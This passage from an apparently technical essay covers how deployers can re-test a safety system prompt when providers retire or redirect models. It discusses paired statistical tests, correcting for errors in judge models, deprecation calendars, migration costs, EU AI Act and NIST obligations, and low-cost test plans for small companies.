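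Sending the same requests to both builds can reduce the number needed. A paired test counts only the requests whose verdicts differ, because matching verdicts carry no information about the change. For the rise from 1% to 3%, if every request that defeated the old build also defeats the new one, then 2% of verdicts differ, all in the same direction, and about 390 requests are enough. If the two builds fail on unrelated requests, about 4% of verdicts differ, in both directions, and the test needs about 770 requests, so pairing saves nothing. Kaya's 8-bit control showed that verdicts can flip both ways even when the overall rate holds, so a deployer shouldn't count on the smaller number.

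Random variation in the model's answers adds noise, and deployers have lost one way of reducing it. Larsen's verdicts were most stable at temperature zero, but Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the latest version of its API, from October 2026, rejects any request that sets the temperature. Google deprecated the setting in July. A deployer can instead send each request several times and average the verdicts, but this multiplies the cost again.

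### Keeping the judge fixed

When harmful answers are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real failures. If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, a true rise in harmful answers from 1% to 3% would appear as a rise from 2.9% to 4.6%, and detecting it would take about 1,830 requests per build instead of 765. Having a person read every flagged answer removes most of this problem and takes little work, since the judge would flag only about 20 to 35 answers out of 765. This review would not find the harmful answers that the judge misses.

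If the judge changes between the two tests, its new error rate can look like a change in the product. A judge that flags 3% of harmless answers instead of 1% would produce an apparent rise of two points even if the model hadn't changed. Judges are often rented models, which also have retirement dates. Casey and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as their judge in a paper from April 2026, and Anthropic retired that model from its own platforms on June 15.

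A deployer should store the old build's full answers, not just the judge's verdicts on them, so that a single judge can score both builds' answers even if the old build is no longer available. Using an open-weight judge that the deployer runs on their own hardware is safer still.

Casey and colleagues also show how to correct for a judge's errors. Three people graded 146 answers together without seeing the automatic scores, which gave estimates of how often each judge was right on good answers and on bad ones. A Bayesian model then carried the uncertainty in those estimates into the comparison between models. In its simplest form, the correction is:

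- true rate ≈ (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

They had to drop one of their three test sets because it contained too few wrong answers to calibrate their judges, which scored correctness rather than harm. This problem would be worse when judging safety, because a safety prompt that works produces very few harmful answers. If 1% of answers were harmful, 500 hand-labelled answers would include about five, so a deployer would have to add known harmful answers to find out how many the judge misses.

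### The calendar

Deployers have to schedule most re-testing around the dates when providers retire models. Casey and colleagues report that a forced migration happens roughly every 12 months and affects every product built on the retired model.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Recent case | What happens to the old name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5, announced September 30, retired November 30, 2026 | Requests fail |
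| OpenAI | 6 months, 3 months for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5, announced June 11, due to shut down December 11, 2026 | Requests fail |
| Google, Gemini API | Varies | Gemini 4 Argon, announced December 1, due to change December 15, 2026 | Another model answers |

Deployers can have less time to test a replacement model than the full notice period. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol, but released that model only on September 29, leaving 73 days of the six-month notice period to test it. OpenAI also gave three months' notice instead of six for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and a customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that this was less than the required notice.

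Google's practice is the riskiest for a safety prompt, because it can send requests for a retired model to a different one without returning an error that would prompt the deployer to rerun safety tests. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, and by October 8 it was sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, lists more such changes. Since December 1, after 29 days' notice, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have also gone to 3.8 Flash, a model from a different class. Google will redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon on December 15, nine weeks after that model's general release, and tells customers that their integrations will "keep working".

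Testing tools can be discontinued too. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service and stored prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026. It advised customers to move their prompts into their own code, which at least puts safety prompts under version control. OpenAI is also closing self-serve fine-tuning, and from January 6, 2027, even active customers can't start new training jobs. This weakens the patch view's case for training the rule into the model, at least for deployers who use OpenAI's hosted models.

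Many developers start too late to run all four cells. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines changes to open-source projects on GitHub that replaced a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82% came after the shutdown date. Developers with longer notice tended to act earlier. About 89% of the changes were late for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, but only 13% were late for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year. However, replacing that API meant rewriting code, which may itself have encouraged planning. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones, and projects that had been through a retirement before were just as likely to be late again.

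Not all the late projects had broken, and hobby projects may be slower than businesses. But after shutdown, a developer who has not stored the old build's answers can no longer measure H(M) or H(M,s) unless another host still offers the model. Amazon Bedrock, for example, sets its own retirement dates for Claude, though another host may run a different build. It is safer to measure both H(M) and H(M,s) when the prompt first goes into use.

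### What migration costs

Published work measures effort more often than money. Kim found that moving a typical application that only sends prompts to a new model meant changing two files and adding six lines of code. Moving applications with a fine-tuned model meant adding nearly 700 lines, because the old training does not transfer to the new base model.

Those numbers are small partly because of what developers skipped. Only 8% of the changes touched a prompt, and 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Developers may test without saying so, and 11% of the changes added at least one line of checking code. Still, most of these projects change the model's name and leave the prompt alone, so they seem to act on the carry-over view, whether or not anyone has thought about it.

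Companies that checked their prompts had different experiences. Casey and colleagues found that the prompt for Claude 3 Haiku "generalizes surprisingly well", and their rewrites for Nova 2 Lite were not clearly better. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that when a product called Tursio moved to newer OpenAI models, some prompts grew from a few lines to a page, and the effort was "still significant" even with a purpose-built set of tests. In *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025) at IBM Japan forecast that a new model will require as much prompt work as new development, but they did not measure this. All three papers concern ordinary tasks, and none measured the gain from a safety prompt.

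The cost of running the test is easier to estimate. Google charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon. If each request uses 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, it costs 2.8 cents. The basic test of 6,120 requests comes to about $170, and the plan with 73,440 requests to about $2,100, before paying for a judge. People's time probably costs more, since someone has to write several hundred distinct requests in each language, check the judge and read the failures.

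### Who is responsible

Only the deployer knows the prompt, the users and the harm the prompt was meant to prevent, so most of the re-testing falls to them. Anthropic advises deployers to test thoroughly well before the retirement date, and OpenAI advises them to run representative requests on both the old and new models. But OpenAI's list of things to compare is outputs, latency and cost, and Google Cloud's main types of regression test cover code, quality and load. A team could follow either list without testing a refusal. Google Cloud also says to repeat the evaluations from when the product was built, but those would cover refusals only if the team had tested them then.

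Someone at the deployer also has to receive the warning that a model will be retired. Kim found that several developers had learned of a retirement from an error message, and notes that emailed notices fail when the account belongs to a contractor. OpenAI now publishes shutdown dates in a format that software can check.

The law puts duties on both providers and deployers, but it rarely mentions model updates, quantization or fine-tuning. The EU AI Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. A company that builds a product on a rented model and sells it under its own name is usually the system's provider, and it has heavier duties if the use is high-risk, such as hiring or credit scoring. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

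A deployer who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The definition does not mention prompts or quantization, but replacing the model under a safety prompt could qualify, and so could deleting the prompt if the system needed it to meet the requirements. Results from the four cells would be useful evidence either way.

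The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI inside regulated products. A deployer therefore needs to check the dates in the current text.

Separate duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies such a model has these duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less than that, quantization takes almost none, and writing a prompt involves no training.

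In the United States, guidance from the standards agency NIST is voluntary. Its 2024 profile for generative AI advises organisations to reassess a model's risks after fine-tuning it or connecting it to a document search. That advice would cover a fine-tuned medical assistant, but it does not mention rewording the system prompt or quantizing the model to 4 bits.

### Can a small deployer afford it?

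A two-person company may have neither the statistical expertise nor the time for this kind of re-testing. One answer is to share test suites. Public sets of harmful requests are free, but they can miss the failures that matter, as AdvBench did with Lyu and colleagues' fine-tuned model. Casey and colleagues likewise found public question sets large but poorly matched to their business. A suite that several clinics or banks built together and kept private would fit their needs better and be less likely to end up in a model's training data.

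Staged rollout, in which a few users get the new build first, limits the damage but detects few failures. If users send about 100 requests a month that the prompt should stop, as in the earlier example, a trial on 1% of traffic would include about one of them a month. The deployer could collect all 100 by sending all traffic to both builds and showing users only the old build's answers, but reaching 765 would still take nearly eight months. Staged rollout, like ordinary monitoring, is much better at revealing over-refusal.

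Providers could take over part of the work. The two cells without the prompt don't depend on the deployer's text, so a provider could run a sector's shared requests once on each pair of versions and publish the results. It couldn't fill in the other two cells without the deployer's prompt. Longer notice would also help, and Kim argues that providers would lose few customers by giving it, since only about 8% of the migrations went to a different provider.

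A deployer who cannot do even that can test just the new build with the prompt in place, using 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. At the prices above this costs about $17, and one person can read the 300 answers to the harmful requests in a day or two, without a judge model. Zero failures would put the failure rate for requests of that kind below about 1%. A few failures would not show whether the prompt or the model caused them, but they would be reason enough to delay the switch while the old build is still available.
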